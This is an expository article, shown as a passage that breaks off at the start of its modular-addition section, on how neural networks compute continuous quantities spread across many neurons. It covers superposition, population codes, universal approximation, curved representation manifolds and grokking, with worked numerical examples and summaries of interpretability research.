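# Interpreting analog computation spread across many neurons

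## What it means for many neurons to compute a quantity together

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Language models such as Claude and GPT are neural networks, and nobody writes their inner procedures by hand. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those procedures from the weights and from the numbers inside a running network. Much of the work looks for parts that have a meaning of their own, such as a neuron that detects curves in an image. But networks also work with quantities that vary continuously, such as a sum, an angle, a position, or a date, and often compute them by adding up the graded activity of many neurons, none of which represents anything alone. This is called analog computation because the amount of activity represents the quantity,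 whereas a logic circuit would use on-off units with separate meanings.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Output weights then scale each neuron's activation, and the layer's output is the sum of these scaled activations.

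For example, three neurons might receive the same number x, compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and have output weights of 1, 2 and 2.

| x | 1 · ReLU(x) | 2 · ReLU(x − 1) | 2 · ReLU(x − 2) | Layer output | x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

For inputs between 0 and 3, this layer computes the square of its input, exactly at whole numbers and to within 0.25 elsewhere. Each neuron contributes a straight line that starts at its own threshold, and these lines add up to an approximate parabola, though no single neuron computes a square.

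The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token. Every later part of the network reads from it and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have written. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes how strongly one position should draw on each of the others available to it, takes the corresponding weighted average of what it reads there, and writes the result into the stream. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. They are the three-neuron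 example on a larger scale, with a vector in place of each output weight:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,v_i$$

Neuron i takes the dot product of the stream x with its input weights w_i, adds its bias b_i, and applies the nonlinear function σ. It then outputs its fixed vector v_i multiplied by the result.

A typical MLP layer has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. They left MLP layers out of the small models they analyzed, partly because they had had much less success understanding those layers.

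The activations at one place in the network form a point in a space with one axis per activation. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions, say three parts of the first activation to four of the second, and measuring how far a point lies along it gives a single value. The axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to hope that a single neuron might mean something.

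### The search for meaningful units

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step approach used at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers first find features, the interpretable building blocks of the computation, and then trace the circuits through which those features interact to produce an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that ends with a check, in which researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. Both approaches depend on the choice of parts. Researchers moved from neurons, the obvious candidates, to directions in activation space because neurons turned out to respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

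The linear representation hypothesis is the reason for that move. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current wording to a 2022 paper from Anthropic: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features a network uses, but it has known counterexamples. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, and numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. The weak form covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues complain that it is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it.

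In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the original definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He thinks only the second matters much. Features behave linearly if the network combines them by adding their vectors and represents greater intensity by scaling them, and a circle of weekdays can meet both conditions. Much of the hypothesis therefore survives, but a circle is still a problem for a method that assigns one direction to each feature. Each point on the circle has its own direction, so there are infinitely many candidates and perhaps no privileged set among them.

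Researchers find directions mainly with sparse dictionaries. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, usually far more than the space has dimensions. A weighted sum of a few of them approximates each activation. Each direction is a candidate feature. The best-known kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder. The Stanford annotator of *Methodological disaster zone*, a 2026 song about interpretability methods, explains two weaknesses of this approach. The pressure to use few directions makes the reconstruction lossy, and even a perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity would not identify one dictionary as the true one.

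A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with transcoder features, their largest replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. They use the replacement to draw an attribution graph, which records how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt, which makes every direct effect between features linear, so the contributions entering a feature add up to its total input. The graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues also perturb features in the original and compare the effects with those the graph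 predicts. The effects broadly match, with some deviations.

A probe is a simple model, often a linear regression, that a researcher fits to read a chosen quantity from the activations. Its accuracy depends on which quantity the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for black and white stones were accurate only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99 percent.

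Patching goes further than reading, because it replaces part of the activations in one run with values from elsewhere to see how the output changes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used it on a language model that tracks how many characters a line of text contains. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count, which changed the model's prediction of a line break.

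### Polysemanticity, superposition and distributed quantities

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as when a neuron in a vision model fires for both poetry and dice. Superposition is one explanation for this. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which works as long as few of them are present at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calculates that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A distributed quantity, by contrast, is a single variable that many neurons represent together, with each neuron carrying part of it.

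All of these can occur together. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a network that must compute, for every pair among many yes-or-no features, whether both are present. A single neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. A hundred features would then need 4,950 neurons, each with one clear meaning. The paper constructs a network that needs far fewer neurons when there are many features. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. To check a particular pair, one averages all the neurons that read both of its members. Responses to other features add little to this average if few features are present. In this network, every neuron responds to many unrelated pairs, and the answer for any one pair has to be read from an average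 over many neurons.

Polysemanticity does not require superposition, though. A network can compute xy as a quarter of the difference between (x + y)² and (x − y)². Some of its neurons will fire when either input is large, so an observer who varies one input at a time may think that they mix two concepts. But the network handles only two variables and may have more neurons than it needs to represent them.

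A quantity can also be distributed across neurons that don't respond to unrelated things and aren't in superposition. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gives a clear example. Ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², as the three in the table do. Their only input is x, so they cannot be responding to unrelated things, and ten dimensions are more than enough to represent one variable, so there is no superposition. None of the ten activations is x² by itself. The output weights pick out one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space that represents x², and changes along the nine directions perpendicular to it do not affect the output. Training a sparse dictionary on the activations alone gives no preference to the direction that matters.

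Anyone who inspects the output weights of such a small network will find the answer immediately. It is harder to find in the post's larger example, where a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions. Each function is spread over ten neurons, so the groups must overlap, and the distributed quantities are themselves in superposition. Separating the overlapping groups would be an achievement, but each function would still be spread over ten neurons, none of which computes x² by itself.

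Redundancy can also be mistaken for a distributed code. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a language model from units with bounded, readable outputs and found that it wired up concepts redundantly, so editing one meant altering every copy. A redundant concept can be read from any one of its copies, while a distributed quantity can't be read from any single neuron. Deleting one neuron may change little in either case, so single deletions are a poor way to tell the two apart.

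The phrase "distributed representation" is too broad to help here. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates two of its uses, composition and superposition. In composition, a "red" neuron and a "circle" neuron jointly represent a red circle, and each keeps its own meaning. He sets aside the trivial sense in which a code looks distributed only because its features do not line up with the axes. His examples use binary neurons, so they do not cover neurons that each carry a graded part of one number. Neuroscience has a closer term, the population code, in which the joint activity of many cells gives a value. Different decoding weights can extract either the value or a transformation of it from the same cells, as in *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026).

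### Storing a quantity and transforming it

Where a network stores a quantity is separate from how it transforms it. In the three-neuron example, x is stored as one number before the layer, and its approximate square is stored as one number after it. Only the computation between them is spread across the three neurons. Conversely, a value spread over many dimensions may pass through a layer unchanged.

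Probes and plots of activations give evidence about what a network stores, which readers easily mistake for evidence about what it computes. The Apollo post describes a network that treats two inputs, x and y, as independent, although they always fall on some complicated curve in the training data. A plot of the activations will show the curve, even though it plays no part in what the network does. In Olah's example, a network has one neuron for each combination of color and shape. A linear probe can read off "red" by adding up the neurons for red shapes, but it would be odd to say that the network has a feature for red. Both examples are hypothetical, so they do not show how often probes and plots mislead researchers about real models, but they do show that reading out a quantity does not establish that anything later in the network uses it.

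A good description of a layer's inputs and outputs does not explain the layer either. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of earlier research on small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where the count restarts after a fixed limit. That research had found compact descriptions of what enters and leaves the MLP layer, but confirming what the layer did in between required running it on every possible input. In their view, such a check provides no understanding of the layer's inner workings. They ask for an explanation that lets one bound the layer's errors from its weights, with far less work than trying every case. This standard is demanding but useful, because it lets us measure understanding by how much work is needed to bound the errors.

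### Neurons with a role but no concept

The neurons in those networks also show why the phrase "no individually meaningful unit" must be used carefully. Each neuron responds to its inputs as a wave, with a frequency it shares with a whole family of neurons and a phase, or shift, of its own. For most of the 512 neurons in the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, a single frequency accounts for more than 96 percent of the variation in the neuron's input. Frequency and phase therefore describe almost completely when such a neuron fires, but they do not correspond to a concept like "the sum is 17" or "the first number is even." The second neuron in the table can also be described exactly, as measuring how far x exceeds 1, but that description does not show that the layer computes squares.

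Here, a unit lacks individual meaning when its activation alone does not determine the quantity and does not match any property of the input that a person would pick out without knowing about the neighboring units. This depends partly on the observer, since someone who had never heard of entropy would find an entropy detector baffling. It also depends on the choice of unit. In the Apollo example, one direction holds x² although no single neuron does, so a layer of individually meaningless neurons may still contain a meaningful direction.

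Some quantities need more than one direction. The character count that Gurnee and colleagues patched lies on a curve that spans six dimensions, and ten dictionary features cover the curve, each active on its own stretch. The researchers regard the curve and the ten features as two valid descriptions of the same thing. But the features break the computation into many small pieces and interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax." Describing the computation with curves also has drawbacks, because it takes a lot of researchers' time and works best when they already know which variable to look for. Whether a complete dictionary of features must exist is still disputed. The practical question is whether tools designed to find units can describe a computation that no unit performs, and how complex that description would be and how much accuracy it would lose.

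## Theory: how sums of neurons give smooth functions and curved codes

### Population vectors

Neuroscientists found that cells in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control movement, jointly represent the direction of a reach. When a monkey reaches, many of these cells each fire fastest if the arm moves in the cell's own preferred direction, and more slowly the further the movement turns away from it. Each cell responds to such a wide range of directions that its activity alone leaves the direction very uncertain, but the cells together determine it well. The population vector is the sum of one arrow per cell, each pointing in the cell's preferred direction with a length proportional to the cell's activity.

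Suppose that eight neurons prefer the angles 0, 45, 90 and so on up to 315 degrees. Each fires at the cosine of the angle between its preference and the true direction, or not at all if the cosine is negative. When the true direction is 30 degrees, four neurons fire:

| Preferred angle | Activity | Horizontal part of arrow | Vertical part of arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.966 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
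| 90° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 315° | 0.259 | 0.183 | −0.183 |
| Sum | | 1.732 | 1.000 |

The summed arrow points to exactly 30 degrees, although no neuron prefers that angle. The most active neuron alone leaves the direction ambiguous, since it would fire just as strongly at 60 degrees. The sum is exact at every other angle too, because the neurons form four opposite pairs. At most one neuron in each pair fires, and its arrow is the projection of the true direction onto the pair's axis. Projections onto four evenly spaced axes add up to twice the original unit vector.

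Without the 45-degree neuron, the sum is (1.049, 0.317) and the estimate drops to about 17 degrees. With 80 evenly spaced neurons, deleting the 45-degree neuron moves the estimate by only 0.75 degrees, because it contributes a much smaller share of the sum.

Real cells are less regular. In *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988) analyzed 475 cells from two monkeys that reached for eight targets. The population vector missed the direction of movement by 14.6 degrees on average when they used the activity predicted by each cell's tuning curve, a fitted curve of activity against direction. The average error was 16.1 degrees with measured firing rates minus each cell's mean rate, and 34.1 degrees with raw rates. Raw rates probably did worse because each cell's baseline activity adds an arrow unrelated to the movement, and these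 arrows cancel only if the preferred directions balance perfectly.

The estimate varied much more when the researchers sampled fewer than about 150 cells, and adding cells beyond that number helped little. They also proved that the population vector is exact if preferred directions cover all directions evenly, each cell's tuning is symmetric around its preference, and cells' baselines and response strengths are unrelated to their preferences. The proof averages over all possible preferred directions, so it describes an infinite population, which the real one approximates.

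Accurate decoding does not show that the brain adds arrows. *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* describes a long debate about whether preferred directions are fundamental or a by-product of controlling muscles. Cells in monkeys' motor cortex have similar tuning when the animals resist a push without moving the arm, and changing posture can alter the tuning. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* favors an account in which the cells' joint activity evolves by its own rules and each cell need not represent a direction.

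The population vector uses the preferred directions as its output weights. *Obtaining Arbitrary Prescribed Mean Field Dynamics for Recurrently Coupled Networks* sets out a more general method, in which neuron i has the tuning curve f(αᵢx + βᵢ) and the output is a weighted sum of the tuning curves:

$$\hat g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i\,f(\alpha_i x+\beta_i)$$

The weights φᵢ minimize the squared difference between this sum and a chosen function g, plus a penalty on large weights. The sum has the same form as an MLP layer with one input and one output, so results about what such layers can compute also apply to population codes.

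### Building a function from neurons

The universal approximation theorem is the most general of these results. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region of inputs, and any error ε greater than zero. There is then a single layer with finitely many neurons that satisfies

$$\Big|\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\Big|<\varepsilon$$

for every x in the region. This holds for virtually every nonlinear function σ in common use. Polynomials are an exception, because a sum of polynomials of some degree never has a higher degree.

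For one input and ReLU neurons, a construction makes the theorem concrete. Cut the range of x into short pieces and join the values of f at the cuts by straight lines. The first neuron supplies the slope of the first line. Each later neuron switches on at the next cut, and its output weight is the change in slope there. Four neurons, for example, approximate the sine of an angle between 0 and 180 degrees, if x measures the angle in units of 45 degrees:

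$$0.707\,\text{ReLU}(x)-0.414\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)-0.586\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)-0.414\,\text{ReLU}(x-3)$$

At 90 degrees, where x is 2, the first two neurons contribute 1.414 and −0.414, which add up to the correct value of 1. The largest error is about 0.07, and with eight neurons it falls to about 0.02. In general, halving the length of the pieces divides the error by about four.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable layer exists, but does not limit its size or show that training will find it. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) explains why no theorem can guarantee a feasible size for every function. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ yes-or-no functions of n yes-or-no inputs, so describing a typical one takes 2ⁿ bits. For n above 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Networks can be small only because the functions people care about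 are special. Lin and colleagues argue that many of these functions are simple polynomials, which a network can build from additions and multiplications.

Addition is easy for a layer, and multiplication takes only four neurons. Lin and colleagues use neurons in pairs with opposite inputs. Write s(z) for σ(z) + σ(−z), where σ is smooth and has a nonzero second derivative σ₂ at zero. Then

$$uv\approx\frac{s(u+v)-s(u-v)}{4\sigma_2}$$

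Near zero, σ(z) is approximately a constant plus a multiple of z plus a multiple of z². Adding σ(z) and σ(−z) cancels the multiple of z. One pair of neurons computes this sum for z = u + v, and a second pair computes it for z = u − v. Subtracting the second sum from the first cancels the constants and leaves a multiple of uv, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. If the second derivative of σ is zero at zero, a bias can shift the input to a point where it is nonzero.

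The approximation is good only for small inputs. With softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU equal to ln(1 + eᶻ), the four neurons give 3.39 for 3 × 2. Dividing both inputs by 10 and multiplying the output by 100 gives 5.94. Larger scale factors make the result arbitrarily accurate without more neurons, but they require very large weights, which training might not reach. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) instead combines three squaring units, because uv is half of (u + v)² − u² − v². If each unit is accurate to within δ, the product is accurate to within 1.5δ.

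A single neuron with a steep threshold can multiply any number of yes-or-no inputs, because their product is 1 only when all of them are 1, and the neuron can detect when their sum reaches its maximum. That neuron has an obvious meaning, "all present." The four neurons in the multiplication formula for continuous inputs have no such meaning individually. Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying n continuous variables in one hidden layer takes at least 2ⁿ neurons, or over a million for 20 variables. A deeper network can multiply 20 variables in pairs, using 76 neurons for the 19 multiplications and some more to carry values forward. Spreading a computation over many layers can therefore greatly reduce the number of neurons it needs.

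### From a sum to an integral

The output weights in the sine example were changes in slope. When the pieces are short, each change is approximately the second derivative of f at the cut, multiplied by the length of a piece. Making the pieces ever shorter turns the sum into an integral:

$$f(x)=f(0)+f'(0)\,x+\int_0^{L} f''(t)\,\text{ReLU}(x-t)\,dt \qquad (0\le x\le L)$$

This equation is exact for any f with a continuous second derivative. There is now a neuron for every threshold t between 0 and L, and f″(t) is the density of output weight at that threshold.

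A quadrature rule approximates an integral by a weighted sum of function values at chosen points. A finite layer of neurons can be such a rule, with each neuron as one of the points. For example, the three-neuron layer that approximates x² has thresholds at 0, 1 and 2 and output weights 1, 2 and 2. The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so these are the points and weights of the trapezoid rule, which gives half weight to the end of the range, here 0.

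Another standard rule puts the points in the middle of each interval, which gives thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, each with an output weight of 2. Like the first layer, this one gives exactly 1, 4 and 9 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and stays within 0.25 of x² in between. At 2.5 it gives 6, where the true value is 6.25 and the first layer gives 6.5. The two layers compute nearly the same function but have no neuron in common, so matching their neurons one to one would not reveal what they share.

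Functions of many inputs have a similar representation:

$$f(x)=\int c(w,b)\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\,dw\,db$$

The integral runs over all input weights w and biases b, and c gives the output weight for each combination. *Constructive Universal Approximation by Infinite-Dimensional Neural Networks via Gaussian-Weighted Ridgelet Transform* (2026) traces this idea to the ridgelet transform, a 1990s procedure for finding a suitable c from f. Drawing neurons at random from a suitable distribution also gives a quadrature rule, whose typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons. Small networks trained on modular addition also approximate an integral, in this case over the phases of waves.

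Even c is not unique. ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) always equals z, so two such pairs with shifted biases can cancel each other up to a constant. Adding these four neurons to a layer, with a bias to remove the constant, leaves its output unchanged. *Ghosts in Neural Networks* (2021) studies this redundancy in the integral, where infinitely many nonzero choices of c give a function that is zero everywhere. The paper applies quadrature to some of these choices, using tanh neurons, and obtains finite networks whose neurons have substantial weights but whose output is close to zero. Some of the cancellation comes from the symmetry of tanh, since reversing the signs of both a neuron's input and output weights changes nothing, but one of the choices cancels for a less obvious reason.

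A layer's function therefore does not determine its neurons. The infinite-width view can still simplify an explanation when a trained layer's neurons cover some family of parameters evenly, because one integral then replaces hundreds of separate terms. But the mathematics also allows the weight function c to consist of a few isolated spikes, each a neuron with a clear role. One has to examine a particular network's weights to tell whether it resembles a smooth integral.

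### Why a network may store a number on a curve

These results describe how a layer transforms a number, but they don't explain why a language model would store a single number, such as a character count, on a curve through six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between capacity and resolution. A network has a limited number of dimensions for everything it represents, but it must keep neighboring values far enough apart for later layers to distinguish them despite noise.

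The table compares four ways of storing 150 values with vectors no longer than 1.

| Layout | Dimensions | Distance between neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three circles, traversed at speeds 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.090 |
| One axis per value | 150 | 1.414 |

A straight line can separate its points better only by getting longer, which makes the vectors for large numbers much longer than those for small ones. Transformers handle such vectors badly. They also rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer, which leaves at most half a turn of angle for all the points on the line. Giving each value its own axis separates the values very well but takes 150 dimensions. It also discards their order, since 42 is as far from 43 as from 140, so a slightly wrong estimate is as bad as a very wrong one.

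The third layout is a compromise. It assigns to each angle θ the vector

$$v(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \cos3\theta,\ \sin3\theta)$$

Each pair of coordinates is a Fourier feature, which represents the number as an angle. The faster pairs move further for the same change in θ, so they separate nearby numbers. Alone, they would be ambiguous, because the third pair has the same value at three different angles. The slow first pair resolves this. All vectors have length 1, but the curve is 2.16 times as long as a single circle. For a quantity that does not repeat, the network would use a curve with two ends, since a closed curve would put 150 next to 1.

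Additional dimensions also help with calculation. If the first pair of coordinates is rotated by some angle, the second by twice that angle and the third by three times that angle, every point slides along the curve by the same amount, so one fixed matrix can add a constant to the stored number. Gurnee and colleagues note that a network can then shift one number and take its dot product with another to test whether they differ by a certain amount, since the dot product is largest when the two line up. If each number lay on a single axis, a dot product would only multiply them, and the result would keep growing with no natural threshold.

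Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, add that later layers begin with linear operations, so it helps if many functions of a number are linear functions of its vector. If a curve's coordinates include z, z² and z³, a later layer can compute any cubic polynomial of z with one linear operation. Each of these arguments describes a benefit of a curved code, but they do not prove that training will produce one or that a curve found in a network serves that purpose.

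### Ripples and ringing

Gurnee and colleagues built two toy models to see what shape such a compromise would take. The first begins with a 150-dimensional unit vector for each of 150 points on a circle. Each vector is similar to its neighbors and perpendicular to those further away. They then kept only the five dimensions that best preserve these similarities. The vectors still form a closed loop, but in a three-dimensional view it ripples up and down as it goes around. As one moves away from a point, similarity to it now falls below zero, becomes positive again, and may keep alternating. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, after the oscillations that follow a sharp peak in signal processing.

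Fourier analysis explains it. Similarity in this model depends only on the separation d between two points, so each row of the table of similarities is the row above it shifted by one place. Sine and cosine waves are the natural components of any such table, because shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency. Reproducing a narrow peak of similarity takes many frequencies. Five dimensions have room for a constant, one wave per turn and two waves per turn, and if these have equal weight, the similarity becomes

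$$\frac{1+2\cos d+2\cos 2d}{5}$$

It is 1 when d is zero, reaches zero at 72 degrees, falls to about −0.25 near 105 degrees, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The missing high frequencies would have cancelled these oscillations.

The second toy model, which has no target table, simulates 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space and treats them as a closed chain. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbors on either side and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve, and their similarities show two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more sharply. In three dimensions, the points can form a curve like the seam of a baseball. The simulation sometimes gets stuck in a worse arrangement, and the researchers then temporarily widen the zone to free it.

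Only the first model has a proof of optimality. For a given table of similarities, keeping only the strongest components gives the smallest possible squared error for that number of dimensions, by a standard result of linear algebra. Applying this result to a trained network assumes that the network benefits from that particular table and that squared error is the right measure of the harm from dropping components. The simulation shows that similar shapes can arise without an exact target, but Gurnee and colleagues chose its forces by hand. In general, no single matrix moves all the points on its curves along by one step, as one does for the Fourier curves, so a code that packs points well is not necessarily good for arithmetic.

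Because of ringing, two values in a real network can have a negative cosine similarity simply because the representation has few dimensions, even if the network doesn't represent them as opposites. Ringing alone could also make character counts 30 apart less similar than counts 60 apart.

### What distance along a curve measures

Straight-line similarity can mislead in this way. Modell and colleagues instead propose measuring how far apart two values are for the network by the distance along the curve. They define a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The distance between two years might be the number of years between them, and the distance between two dates might be the shorter way around the calendar.

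Their theory has two hypotheses. The first is that a continuous, one-to-one map takes each value to a unit vector. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the vectors then have the same topology as the feature, so a cycle becomes a loop and an interval becomes a curve with two ends. The second is that for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth and decreasing function g of the squared distance d². From these they prove that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the feature:

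$$L_{\text{curve}}=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L_{\text{feature}}$$

The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When d is small, this is approximately −2g′(0)d², so the curve scales every small step along the feature by the same factor. Adding up the steps gives the result. On the curve made of three circles, cosine similarity is about 1 − (7/3)d² for small d, which gives a factor of 2.16, the same as the increase in length over a single circle. The ripples and the ringing do not affect the result, because the calculation uses only nearby points.

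Modell and colleagues tested this on colors and dates in a text embedding model from OpenAI, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in the language model GPT-2 small. They estimated distance along each curve by linking neighboring points and adding up the lengths of the links. For dates, the estimates correlated at 0.97 with distance around the calendar, while the evidence for colors was weaker. The years lay along their curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. When the researchers replaced each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, the correlation for years rose to 0.99.

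The change of scale is plausible, since a model might well distinguish recent years more finely, but it weakens the test. Any smooth curve of this kind has a scale on which equal steps cover equal lengths, so a straight-line fit is informative only if something other than the curve determines the scale. The theorem takes the metric as given. In the tests on the embedding model, Modell and colleagues also had to keep only a few principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. The components they removed often had clear structure too, which suggests that similarity between dates in the model depends on more than their positions on a circle.

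### Curves from the statistics of text

Modell and colleagues' theory assumes the relation between similarity and distance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from the text on which a model trains. They start with how often two months appear near each other, which depends mainly on the interval between them. For example, January and February co-occur about as often as November and December. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount barely changes how often they co-occur.

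They prove their results for word embeddings, simple models that assign one vector to each word and learn only from how often pairs of words appear together. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which i and j co-occur, the relevant table is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

An entry in the table is positive if its two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Earlier research showed that the embeddings consist of the table's strongest components. Under translation symmetry, each row in the part of the table for the twelve months is a shifted copy of the last, just like the similarities in the five-dimensional toy model. The components of this part are therefore sine and cosine waves, so the months must lie on a curve that combines circles they go around at different speeds.

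The theory also predicts the sizes of the circles. In the data, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance, at a rate described by a constant σ. For a cycle with many evenly spaced words, the circle with n waves per turn then has a radius proportional to

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

When σ is 1, the second circle has about half the radius of the first, and the third circle has about a third, so a two-dimensional plot shows a plain circle, while ripples appear in the third dimension. Because years do not repeat, Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve for them, made of waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers. These predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and resembled the activations of large language models.

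Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table, which covered 25,000 words, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order because other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" has the opposite pattern. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not. In the researchers' model, the seasonal components grow stronger as the number of seasonal words increases, while the deletion changes only 144 numbers, so with enough seasonal words the deletion has almost no effect.

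*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof from cycles to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, the co-occurrence statistics of the 24 major and minor chords are almost unchanged when every chord moves up by the same interval, or when a mirror reflection exchanges major and minor chords. The symmetric part of the co-occurrence table accounts for 82 percent of its variation. For this symmetry, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for each kind of chord. The chords' actual embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but this was not a fully independent test because the researchers calculated the prediction from the same chorales and rotated it to fit. They also reanalyzed how language models represent stars and other celestial objects, and in five of seven models they found the wave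 patterns that the theory predicts for points on a sphere.

These theorems show that symmetric statistics force a curved geometry on word embeddings. The symmetry must hold at least approximately, and the exact formulas also require evenly spaced words and enough dimensions. For large language models, the evidence is that the observed shapes resemble the predicted ones. Karkada and colleagues give an example that their theory doesn't cover, because word embeddings can't adjust to context. "May" is both a month and a verb, and when a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer.

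Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can read a word's position from the waves in its embedding. For a one-dimensional quantity, the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. A linear probe should therefore decode years or dates well even in a model that never calculates with them.

Co-occurrence and limited capacity could therefore each produce the same ripples, and both may do so in one model. The two explanations differ in what determines the sizes of the waves. Karkada and colleagues calculate the sizes from word counts, while Gurnee and colleagues calculate them from how sharply a network needs to distinguish nearby values. Co-occurrence can shape the vector for a month from the start, because a month has a word that appears near other words in text. But the number of characters since the last line break has no word of its own, so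 the model has to compute it, and the statistics of word pairs can't fully explain its curve.

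## Small networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition is addition that restarts at zero on reaching a fixed limit p, called the modulus. On a clock face p is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to output (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. It gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and picks the candidate with the highest logit. Researchers understand how networks do modular addition better than they understand any other computation spread across many neurons, partly because they can run the network on every possible input and know exactly what it has to compute.

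### The clock algorithm

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 can be placed on a circle. Given a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p and place each number a at the angle wa. Adding two numbers then adds their angles, and a full turn leads back to the same point, just as adding p leaves a number unchanged in modular addition.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer had learned to use such circles. They trained a one-layer model with 512 neurons on 30 percent of all pairs for p = 113. The model soon answered its training pairs perfectly but failed on the others. It took about 10,000 passes through the training data to answer almost all of the others correctly too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

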